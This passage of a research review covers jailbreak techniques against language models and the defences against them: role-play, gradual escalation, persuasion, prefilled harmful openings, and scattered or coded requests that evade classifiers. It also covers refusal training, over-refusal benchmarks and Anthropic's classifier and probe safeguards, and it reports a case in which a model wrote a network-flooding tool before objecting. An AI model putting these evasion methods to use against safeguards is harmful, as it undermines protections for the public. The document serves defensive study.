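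An independent experiment suggests that persuasion techniques used on people do not work consistently on models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested making an excessive request, accepting the refusal and then asking for less. This raised Claude Opus 5's compliance with the smaller request from 29.3% to 65.8%, but lowered compliance by between 15.5 and 23 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. These requests were only for unflattering opinions about institutions. Jordan also tested requests that the models had refused in public benchmarks, many of them for usable material such as instructions or code, and the technique did not significantly increase any model's compliance.

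Nobody knows exactly why persuasion works on a language model. Meincke and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that models learn from human text in which people defer to experts and return favours, and that human raters then reward polite and cooperative replies. If so, the weakness comes from the same training that teaches a model to recognise when a user is frightened, or to keep to a format agreed 20 messages earlier. A model that didn't respond to social cues would be harder to manipulate with flattery, but worse at explaining a diagnosis to a worried parent.

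### Fiction and role-play

Role-play is one of the oldest ways to attack an assistant. The "Do Anything Now" prompts asked ChatGPT to play a character who was exempt from the rules, and personas still work on some models. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared five families of multi-turn strategy on 15 proprietary models. Role-play had the highest average success rate at 29.9%, and gradual escalation had the lowest at 20.0%. Success rates varied much more between models than between strategies. Within every strategy family, the most and least resistant models were at least 79 percentage points apart.

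Role-play attacks exploit the assistant's ability to write in a voice other than its own. This ability has legitimate uses. Novelists need convincing villains, a manager may want to rehearse a difficult meeting, and a bank may want a simulated fraudster for staff training. But an instruction to stay in character can conflict with the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which makes role-play a case of the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described.

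Fiction should be easier to handle than a claim of permission. Whether testing a server is legitimate depends on whether the user owns it, but a working recipe for a poison is just as dangerous when a character in a novel recites it. A developer can therefore train the model to write the scene without the usable detail. Most novels would lose nothing, although a very technical thriller might.

Models already distinguish between explaining a subject and supplying usable content. When Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable content as requests for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263. The distinction helps less when the text itself can cause harm. For example, a scam letter in a short story can be good fiction, but anyone can still copy it and send it.

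### Gradual escalation

In gradual escalation, a user approaches a forbidden request through a series of milder ones. This depends on the model's use of earlier turns, which also lets a user say "make the second paragraph shorter" without pasting in the document again. *MT-JailBench* (2026) attributes multi-turn attacks to the same ability to accumulate context and infer intent that makes assistants useful.

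*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) argues that current alignment methods mostly use standalone prompt-response pairs, so models learn little about how a user's position shifts over a conversation. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) reports pilot experiments with simulated mental-health conversations, in which models tended to refuse an extreme request at the start but were more likely to cross a boundary late in a conversation that had escalated slowly.

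Conley and Chang's test covers all five strategies and compares single-turn with multi-turn attacks on 15 models. Both researchers work for Cisco, which sells security products and so benefits when customers doubt a model's built-in protection. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made 6,986 attacks across all the models in conversations where the attacker could adapt. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% in conversations. The table shows some of the results.

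| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks better over several turns than in a single prompt, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of all 15 models. A company choosing by single-turn score would have picked GPT-5.4 over Nova 2 Lite, even though multi-turn attacks succeeded three times as often against GPT-5.4. Settings also matter, since turning on reasoning roughly halved the multi-turn success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast.

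The single-turn and multi-turn tests used different sets of attacks, so the gap between the two columns does not measure the effect of extra turns alone. Conley and Chang deliberately chose difficult prompts and tested the models without a finished product's filters, so the figures are not estimates of what happens in ordinary use. The rates count attacks, and each conversation contained almost five on average, so the share of conversations in which at least one attack succeeded could be higher than these rates. Developers have since released newer models, but the case for running both kinds of test does not depend on these particular scores.

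More conversation does not always make a model easier to manipulate. When Jordan had nine models first answer a harmless question on the same topic, all nine complied less with the later request. An early refusal may also make later attempts less likely to succeed. Jordan cites an analysis by Singhania and colleagues in which attack success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% in conversations that opened with a refusal. This is only a correlation, since the requests a model refuses immediately may be ones it would have kept refusing anyway.

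A developer could prevent escalation by making the model treat every message as the first. This would also end most of what people use assistants for, including editing, tutoring and debugging. A milder remedy would be to treat any movement towards a sensitive subject as suspicious, but honest users also move towards such subjects. A nursing student may start by asking how a painkiller works and end by asking at what dose it becomes dangerous.

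### What dialogue tells the model

Conversation also gives the defender information. A filter can only pass or block a single ambiguous message, whereas an assistant can ask what the help is for. The answer has some value even though it may be a lie, because someone with a real bug bounty contract can usually name the programme and its limits, and a specific lie gives the model something to compare with what the user says later.

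One of the logs from Talos shows that such a comparison is useful but can come too late. A user asked for a tool to flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test defences he had built for home networks. After some questions about the target, the model wrote it. Later messages suggested that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model then objected repeatedly, but it had already delivered a basic version of the tool.

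*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) calls it "intent drift" when a conversation gradually moves away from its declared purpose. Each step may look harmless, so a safeguard has to follow the whole session to detect the drift.

OpenAI has been working on a related problem with users in distress. According to AllMind, it acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could be less reliable in long interactions. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) announced an update in May that helps ChatGPT recognise risk as it emerges over time. NeuronFeed reports that in the company's own tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% for cases of possible harm to others. These tests did not measure resistance to deliberate deception by users, though defending against it also requires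 connecting new messages with earlier ones.

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a model to look for deception directly. Before each reply, the model lists signs of manipulation in the conversation so far, such as appeals to authority or a steady narrowing towards a harmful subject. It then makes the best case for an innocent reading of the user's intent and for a hostile one, and scores how plausible each is. Writing out both cases is meant to stop the model from settling on an answer first and justifying it afterwards. The model uses this analysis to set a risk score from 1 to 5, which determines whether it answers fully, answers with limits or declines.

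The researchers applied this to Llama-3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and tested it with seven kinds of multi-turn attack, two of which were not in its training. The attacks' average success rate fell from 74.9% to 14.5%, compared with 31.4% for the best existing defence they tried. The model answered 93.3% of harmless requests that sounded sensitive and refused the rest.

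## Training the model to refuse

The TRACE researchers made a model more cautious by training it on examples, and every major developer uses similar training to make its assistant decline harmful requests. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review, lists this kind of training as one of five current safeguard practices.

Refusal training stays with the model wherever it runs, unlike monitoring and access control. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives the example of an analyst at a defence agency who runs a downloaded model on a closed network. No company filters the exchange, so the model itself has to distinguish a request to summarise reports of a chemical plant accident from a request for help causing one.

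### Examples, comparisons and known attacks

Refusal training works very well against plain requests. Without safety training, a language model continues a dangerous question much as it continues any other text, often with an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two small open-weight models. Llama-2 7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of them without safety training and 0% with Meta's safety training. Gemma 7B gave harmful replies to 85.4% without safety training and 2.1% with Google's.

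Training a model to refuse usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests and pair each harmful one with a refusal and each harmless one with a helpful reply. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make those replies more likely. The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones, because a model trained only on refusals could learn to refuse all requests that mention poison, even harmless ones.

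The next stage is preference training, in which the developer has two replies to the same request and a judgement, from a person or another model, about which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict these judgements, and the assistant learns to write replies that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. Both methods also train the model on bad replies, which supervised examples don't include. Comparisons can also capture degrees of quality, for example that a refusal with a useful alternative is better than a bare one.

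Developers also train the model on known attacks. Red-teamers record the prompts that got through, pair them with the replies the model should have given, and add the pairs to the training data. This makes the model more likely to refuse those attacks and similar ones. Unfamiliar kinds of request can still get through because of the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described.

Scale AI trained one of NVIDIA's open-weight models, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, with supervised fine-tuning on dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts from its red team, then continued with DPO. It reports that on FORTRESS, a benchmark that scores risk from 0 to 100, the first stage cut the model's score from 25.8 to 20.8 without adding refusals of harmless requests. The later stages cut the risk score to 15.3 but raised the over-refusal score from 8.0% to 12.5%. Scale AI's red team helped build both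 the training data and the benchmark, so the gain may be smaller on other tests.

### Reasoning about a policy and answering in part

Examples teach a model which requests to refuse but leave it to work out why. Several newer methods give it the reasons in writing.

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in late 2024 for models that reason before they answer. A model receives a request with the company's written safety policy and writes out reasoning that applies the policy to the request. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the model to produce the same kind of reasoning and answer without it. During later reinforcement learning, a second model that can read the policy grades the answers. Before it answers, the trained model can recall what the policy permits and apply it to a request unlike any in the training data, but a convincing lie about the user's purpose can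 still mislead it.

Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution. In the original method, from 2022, the model criticised and rewrote its own replies to follow written principles, and was then trained on the rewrites. A model, rather than people, also judged which of two replies fitted the principles better, and these preferences were used for further training. The current constitution also explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants, hoping that the model will apply them sensibly to new situations.

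OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025. Older refusal training largely taught the model to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should decline. Safe-completion training instead grades the answer, penalising unsafe content, more heavily when the possible harm is greater, and otherwise rewarding helpfulness. If someone asks how burglars defeat a certain lock, the model can explain that the lock is weak and recommend a better one without giving a working method. This approach suits dual-use questions and gives users less to gain from lying about their purpose.

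Scale AI's results suggest that reasoning lowers risk considerably even before any extra training. The original Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had a risk score of 56.4 with reasoning off and 25.8 with it on. Training lowered the score without reasoning to 38.1, still higher than the original model's score with reasoning. Scale AI did not separately test how much a written policy adds.

### Why refusal is a tendency and not a rule

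Refusal training changes the probabilities with which the model picks each next token. It does not add a rule like those in ordinary software, which run every time their condition is true. Qi and colleagues found that in the models of the time, refusal training changed these probabilities mainly at the very start of a reply.

Researchers found that Llama-2 7B Chat began its replies to harmful instructions with one of two stock refusals 96.1% of the time. They then took versions of Llama and Gemma without safety training and made each reply begin with a short apology and refusal. Harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Even without safety training, these models had learned from ordinary text that people who start by refusing rarely go on to help.

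Safety training can exploit the same shortcut. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability that the reply starts that way, multiplied by the probability that it continues once it has started:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose that before training, a reply has a 50% chance of opening in the wrong way and, if it does, a 90% chance of continuing that way. The chance of both is 45%. If training cuts the first chance to 0.1% and leaves the second unchanged, the chance of both falls to 0.09%, and the model looks 500 times safer in a test. But if something causes a reply to open in the wrong way, it still has a 90% chance of continuing.

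Qi and colleagues tested real models for this weakness by comparing the safety-trained and original versions token by token as they processed harmful answers. The two versions differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2 7B Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and when they supplied 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%. They called this concentration of safety training's effects in the first few tokens shallow safety alignment, and argued that it helps explain why several apparently unrelated kinds of jailbreak work. It is also relevant to how easily retraining can remove refusals from a downloaded model.

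The usual training methods do little to teach a model to refuse after the opening words of a reply. The example replies people write don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then switch to a refusal partway through. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model itself generates. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for continuing one.

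### Making refusals deeper

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues wrote 256 "recovery" examples of a kind that people don't usually write. In some, the refusal came immediately, and in others it came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed these with ordinary requests to preserve the model's normal behaviour, and trained Llama-2 7B Chat a little further on the mixture.

After this, the model continued a harmful answer in 2.8% of cases instead of 42.1% when given the first five tokens, and in 4.5% instead of 57.0% when given the first 40. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The method was less effective against attacks that use automatically optimised text, whose success rate on the same harmful instructions fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers, told Princeton Engineering that deep alignment is necessary but not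 sufficient for more robust defences.

Later work found a drawback of the deepening method that the helpfulness score had not shown. In tests reported in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), the method made nine models refuse substantially more ordinary questions about mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The paper's alternative checks the model's internal signals of harm at any point in a reply, which is closer to attaching a probe than to changing how the model writes. It kept refusals of ordinary questions near zero up to 600 tokens into a reply.

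*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) divided preference training into stages. Across three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO. The effect lasted well beyond the start of a reply, and average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. The models were also safer when a reply had already started badly.

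*ShallowDefend* (2026) is based on the view that an early decision is useful but can be improved. The model first assesses the conversation, then makes a decision, and only then replies. Training changes its behaviour mostly during the assessment and around the decision, when a conventional model would already be answering. When the researchers overwrote the decision, they could make the reply safer or less safe. The reply therefore depends on the assessment, so a mistaken assessment will carry through to the reply. The paper reports that training also made the reply itself safer, whatever the decision.

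*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites several studies which found that refusals depend on a small share of a model's internal components. If so, training the model to refuse even when it is partway through a response may not be enough.

Outsiders cannot easily measure how far into a response the effect of safety training extends in the leading closed models. The token-by-token comparison requires the model's probabilities and usually a version from before safety training, and outsiders have neither for GPT, Claude or Gemini. Some symptoms of shallow refusals are still visible to them. Ma and colleagues observed that Gemini 3 Pro often gave part of the answer before it recognised the request's harmful purpose and added a warning.

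### The price of refusing too much

When a programmer fixing software asks how to kill a thread, meaning a running part of a program, a badly calibrated model refuses because of the word "kill". Researchers call this over-refusal, a false positive made by the model itself.

If a test contains only harmful requests, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Better tests therefore pair harmful requests with harmless ones on similar subjects and score both. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande et al., 2025) contains 500 such pairs about weapons, political violence and crime. One pair consists of a request for a laboratory protocol for a nerve agent and a request for the same kind of protocol for aspirin.

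For each harmful request, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about the reply, such as whether it states specific quantities. A panel of language models answers these by majority vote, and the answers determine the risk score. This makes it harder for a vague or invented reply to count as a successful attack. A second score records how often the model refuses the harmless requests paired with the harmful ones, and lower is better for both scores.

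| Model (2025) | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

Among these four models, those with lower risk over-refused more, but the size of the trade-off varied a lot. OpenAI's o1 had about a quarter of Claude's over-refusal, and its risk was less than eight points higher. Companies have since replaced all four models.

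Scale AI made another Nemotron model, Bolt, safer with almost no loss of usefulness by training it to decline requests to profile people, such as flagging which job candidates are probably foreign-born. The share it declined rose from 8% to 59%, though it went along with about four in ten. It still completed 99.8% of matching lawful tasks. It also declined 54% of profiling requests in two areas that the training data left out. The boundary here is unusually easy to learn because removing the profiling from a request leaves a clearly lawful task. Much of biology and computer security has no boundary that clear.

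A test's results also depend on how it recognises refusals. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* gives models both toxic prompts and harmless but sensitive ones, and classifies each reply by looking for typical refusal phrases. This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but it could miss a refusal in unusual words. It also handles safe completions poorly, because a reply that declines the dangerous half of a question and answers the rest has to count as either a refusal or an answer.

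### The Artificial Analysis index and the Gray Swan tracker

On 1 December 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched an index that combines both kinds of error in one score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index draws on five tests. Four of them are public: OR-Bench-AA, FORTRESS-AA, Iris Safety-AA and CyberSecEval-AA. The company developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques.

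The index averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on refusals. Depending on the weight, a useless model that refuses everything can score higher than a mediocre one. For example, if refusals counted for two thirds of a simple weighted average, a model that refuses everything would score 67, while one that refuses 60% of harmful requests and answers 75% of harmless ones would score 65. A good model that refuses 90% and answers 96% would score 92. A buyer should therefore look at the two rates as well as the combined score.

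Artificial Analysis limits the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out areas like bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement. This makes the scores easier to defend, but a good score is less informative about the dual-use requests that cause developers the most trouble.

The index also doesn't measure refusal training alone. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. These setups reasonably approximate what a motivated user would face, but part of a closed model's score may come from the filters around it.

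*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the launch of Gray Swan's public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, two of which measure how well safeguards hold against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons, using both single messages and longer conversations. The table gives the chance that one attempt succeeds for three models with reports from November.

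| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |

Attempts to get help with chemical misuse were about four times as likely to succeed against Gemini 4 Neon as against GPT-6.2 Astra. For biological misuse, they were about twice as likely to succeed. The success rates were all low, but low rates offer less protection against a determined user who can try again than against a curious user who tries once.

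### What a fixed set of attacks can show

A fixed set of attacks is good for comparing models, because every model faces the same ones, and for checking whether a new version has lost some of the old one's resistance. The results also show developers where to add training examples.

A refusal test set becomes less useful as developers improve their models. Stanford AIMS Lab lists its versions of two widely used sets, *XSTest* and *HarmBench*, as saturated, meaning they no longer separate the best models well. *XSTest* pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are unsafe. *HarmBench* has 400 harmful requests. The saturated version makes these requests directly, whereas the original wrapped them in 16 kinds of attack. A high score on the direct version therefore shows only that a model refuses undisguised requests.

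Standard safety benchmarks can be a misleading guide to how well a model resists attack. In Ma and colleagues' results, the Chinese model Doubao 1.8 scored 82% on standard benchmarks and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 67%. Under known jailbreak attacks, Doubao fell to 31% and Grok to 46%, which put Grok second of the five language models.

The choice of attacks can also favour some models. Knight and colleagues developed their prompts by probing existing models, and acknowledge that this may be unfair to models similar to those they probed. They spread the work roughly evenly across OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a group of other developers to reduce the problem. Public prompts can also end up in training data, so Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private.

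If a model resists all 500 attacks in a random sample of those it will face, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. Real attackers drop what fails and build on what works rather than sampling at random, and a fixed set of attacks cannot reproduce this. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported FAR.AI's measurements of the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. Two resisted, and the other two could be jailbroken for under $300 each.

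Gray Swan's public contests come closer to real conditions because participants can change their approach as they go. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which broke a model. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. About three quarters of the participants never succeeded, and the other 1,179 averaged 133 breaks each.

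## Classifiers that check the conversation

Refusal training has to work within the same model that the user is trying to manipulate. A classifier is a separate model that only outputs a score. Because it doesn't have to complete a reply or stay in character, it mostly avoids the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues found in assistants. It can still misclassify a conversation, and every check takes computing time. Since early 2025, developers have tried to reduce both problems without blocking too many legitimate users.

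### From a list of rules to a score

Anthropic's method starts with a written list of the content a classifier should block and the content it should allow. The company calls this list a constitution, but it is separate from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave. The permitted content matters as much as the forbidden content, because a list that named only nerve agents would not specify whether the classifier should allow chemistry homework.

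A language model then writes many example conversations for each entry, and each conversation takes its label from that entry. The developer trains the classifier on this synthetic data, without having to wait for examples from real criminals. When the rules change, the developer can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifier. Anthropic did this for Fable 5's biology classifier in the summer of 2026. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the new rules, and after retraining, staff checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests.

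For each exchange x, the classifier computes a score s(x), for example between 0 and 1. The system compares it with a threshold t:

block if s(x) > t

Suppose a service handles 100,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. With invented but typical-looking figures, three settings of t might give these results.

| Threshold t | Harmful exchanges missed (of 100) | Harmless exchanges blocked (of 99,900) |
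|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 3,000 |

Lowering t from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 20 more harmful exchanges and blocks 180 more harmless ones. Lowering it further to 0.1 catches only 8 more and blocks 2,800 more, because the remaining harmful exchanges look the most ordinary. Changing t can only reduce one type of error by increasing the other. To reduce both, the developer needs a classifier whose scores better separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

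This also means that two classifiers can only be compared fairly at the same false positive rate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the main source on Anthropic's current design, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore set most of their thresholds so that each classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They could then compare how many attacks each classifier missed.

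Users see a reply while the model is still writing it, so the classifier has to update its score as the text grows. The system cuts the reply off the first time the score passes the threshold t, so a long answer has many chances to be blocked by mistake.

### The 2025 version and its blind spots

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic published the first Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025. One classifier read the user's prompt and another read the model's reply. Red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours attacking an early version without finding a universal jailbreak. In automated tests, a later version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused 0.38% of real traffic and added about 23% to the cost of running the model, which Cunningham and colleagues say limited its practical use.

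Each classifier checked only half of the conversation, and further testing found two families of attack that exploited this. In one, the user scatters a request through harmless material, so the prompt classifier never receives it in one piece. In the other, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, and the reply classifier doesn't flag it because it doesn't have the question.

Both kinds of attack made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that combined scattering with disguise. This did not reassure Cunningham and colleagues, because the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers can look for versions that do less damage. Zhu and colleagues later found that the strongest jailbreak of Opus 4.6 reduced its performance by almost nothing, which supports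 this concern.

### Reading the reply together with the question

The 2026 design replaces the two classifiers, which each saw only one side of the exchange, with a single exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt alone, then scores the reply together with the prompt, in small batches as the model writes. A request scattered in pieces often becomes recognisable once the model starts combining them. A coded answer is also easier to recognise alongside the question that set up the code.

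The researchers did this without special training by running their existing prompt classifier, built on the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, on the whole exchange. This classifier was larger than the old reply classifier and now had to process every reply, so the safeguards used about 50% more compute than before.

To reduce running costs, they put a smaller classifier in front of it. The small one checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the large one, which makes the decision. Passing an exchange on is not a refusal, so the first stage can raise many false alarms without users noticing. But it must not miss attacks, because the second stage never receives an exchange that the first one clears. The researchers set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal collections.

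The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the large classifier on everything costs 1, the pair costs roughly

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Any further saving had to come from the part that reads everything. OpenAI also uses two tiers, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first tier looks for a topic such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak.

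### Probes

A probe makes the first stage almost free. While the main model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, for every token. A separate classifier has to process the text from scratch, but a linear probe only multiplies the activations by a set of learned weights and adds up the results:

z = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations at one token, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and a higher z means harm is more likely. In the paper's example, a probe on every layer of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

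The probe is difficult to train because each label covers a whole conversation, while the probe has to score every token. If two conversations open with the same page of harmless chemistry and only one later turns dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% alarm throughout the shared page.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They averaged z over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word could not trigger a block. They also weighted the error at each token in proportion to exp(z̄/τ), where z̄ is the averaged score and τ controls how sharply the weighting favours high scores. Training therefore depends mostly on the tokens that the probe already rates as harmful. This lets the probe rate the shared page as harmless and raise the alarm when the danger appears. A confident alarm in a conversation that stays harmless is heavily penalised.

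The best probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human red-teaming. It beat the small first-stage classifier and almost matched the large one. But it also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a drawback in a safeguard meant for chemistry and biology.

The probe and the large classifier worked better together than either alone or than two separate classifiers combined, because their mistakes overlapped less. A plausible reason is that a disguised request can fool a separate classifier, but the main model has to interpret the request to answer it, and its activations reflect some of that interpretation.

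In the final system, a probe checked every exchange and passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which combined the probe's score (weighted 0.55) with the score from a classifier built from Haiku 4.5 (weighted 0.45). The system used 3.5% of the compute of the team's rebuilt version of the 2025 design. If the 2025 design adds about 23% to the compute needed to run a model, the new system adds less than 1%.

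### What the red-teamers found

Anthropic offered bounties of up to $35,000 for breaking these systems. Participants had to find one technique that would get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the key details in an unprotected model's answer. A technique counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it worked on more than five of the eight.

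| System | Compute (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Worked on all eight | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, but this depends on the definition. For their headline result, they count only techniques that worked on all eight questions. A footnote in their paper instead defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a domain. One technique worked on at least six of the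 eight, so by that definition it was arguably universal.

The bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, but experts working outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Red-teaming also exposed ordinary software faults that let attacks through no matter how good the classifier was.

The systems are ranked on very few high-risk vulnerabilities. A system no better than the 2025 design would have yielded 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The evidence for reading the reply in context is stronger. The three systems that do so had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the 2025 design's rate. Even this comparison is rough, because the team changed some of the questions and the rewards between rounds.

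The drop in refusals is also smaller than it looks. The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the original 2025 version's 0.38%, but the paper's rebuilt version of that original design refused only 0.073%. Most of the improvement came from something other than the new architecture. The reduction in compute is much larger and doesn't depend on the luck of a few red-teamers.

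### Predicting how good a probe will be

Every new model needs a new probe because its activations differ from the previous model's. Wu and Wei (2026) asked whether a developer can predict a probe's quality before collecting the labelled examples (*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*). They trained probes on 20 open-weight models, using from 32 to a million labels, for six tasks that included detecting harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections.

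The datasets consist of pairs of texts that share nearly every word, such as a request about counterfeit banknotes and one about stage money, so that a probe can't succeed by spotting suspicious vocabulary. The error, E, is the chance that the probe scores a random harmless example higher than a random harmful one. E is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfect probe.

With plenty of labels, the error falls to a floor that depends on the size of the monitored model. For N billion parameters,

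E(N) = A × N^(−α)

On the task of telling true statements from false ones, the Qwen2.5 models gave A = 0.15 and α = 0.22, which means that doubling the model's size lowers the floor by about 14%. With D labels, the error is still above this floor by an amount that shrinks as labels accumulate:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

For the same models, B was 3,400. The formula gives a model with 7 billion parameters an error floor of about 0.10, and predicts an error of 0.32 with 1,000 labels and 0.14 with 10,000. For a model with 72 billion parameters, it predicts an error of about 0.18 with 1,000 labels. The measured errors typically differed from the predictions by about 0.03.

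The same two laws fitted five families of models, though with different constants. Each doubling in model size lowered the floor by 24% for Qwen3.5 but by only 7% for Ministral-3. Wu and Wei fitted the laws to a family's smaller models and predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

If this holds for the largest commercial models, probes should work better as models grow, so this defence would improve with capability. But Wu and Wei tested no model above 72 billion parameters, and their jailbreak examples came from fixed public templates and simple encodings, not from people adapting to the probe. Their measure also averages over all possible thresholds. A deployed safeguard needs a threshold that blocks very few harmless requests, perhaps one in a thousand, and a probe with a good average can still perform badly at that threshold.

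### Fable 5 and the four kinds of security work

Very few of the questions people ask an assistant are about weapons, but computer security is mixed in with programming, one of the main things people use assistants for. Claude Fable 5 is an example of a developer applying the same kind of classifiers to computer security.

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. The cyber safeguard has the two stages described above, a probe on all traffic and then a larger classifier. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company started the safeguard's training data with a collection of forbidden exchanges, then added imitations of the jailbreaks that worried it most and attacks from automated red-teamers. It favoured long tasks in which the model works through many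 steps.

In July, Anthropic published the four categories that these classifiers should tell apart.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
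| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, though some blocks will happen by mistake |

Penetration testing is an authorised attack on a system to find its weak points, and an exploit is code that uses a flaw to break in. Anthropic classes an activity as prohibited when it is far more useful to attackers than to defenders, but acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques.

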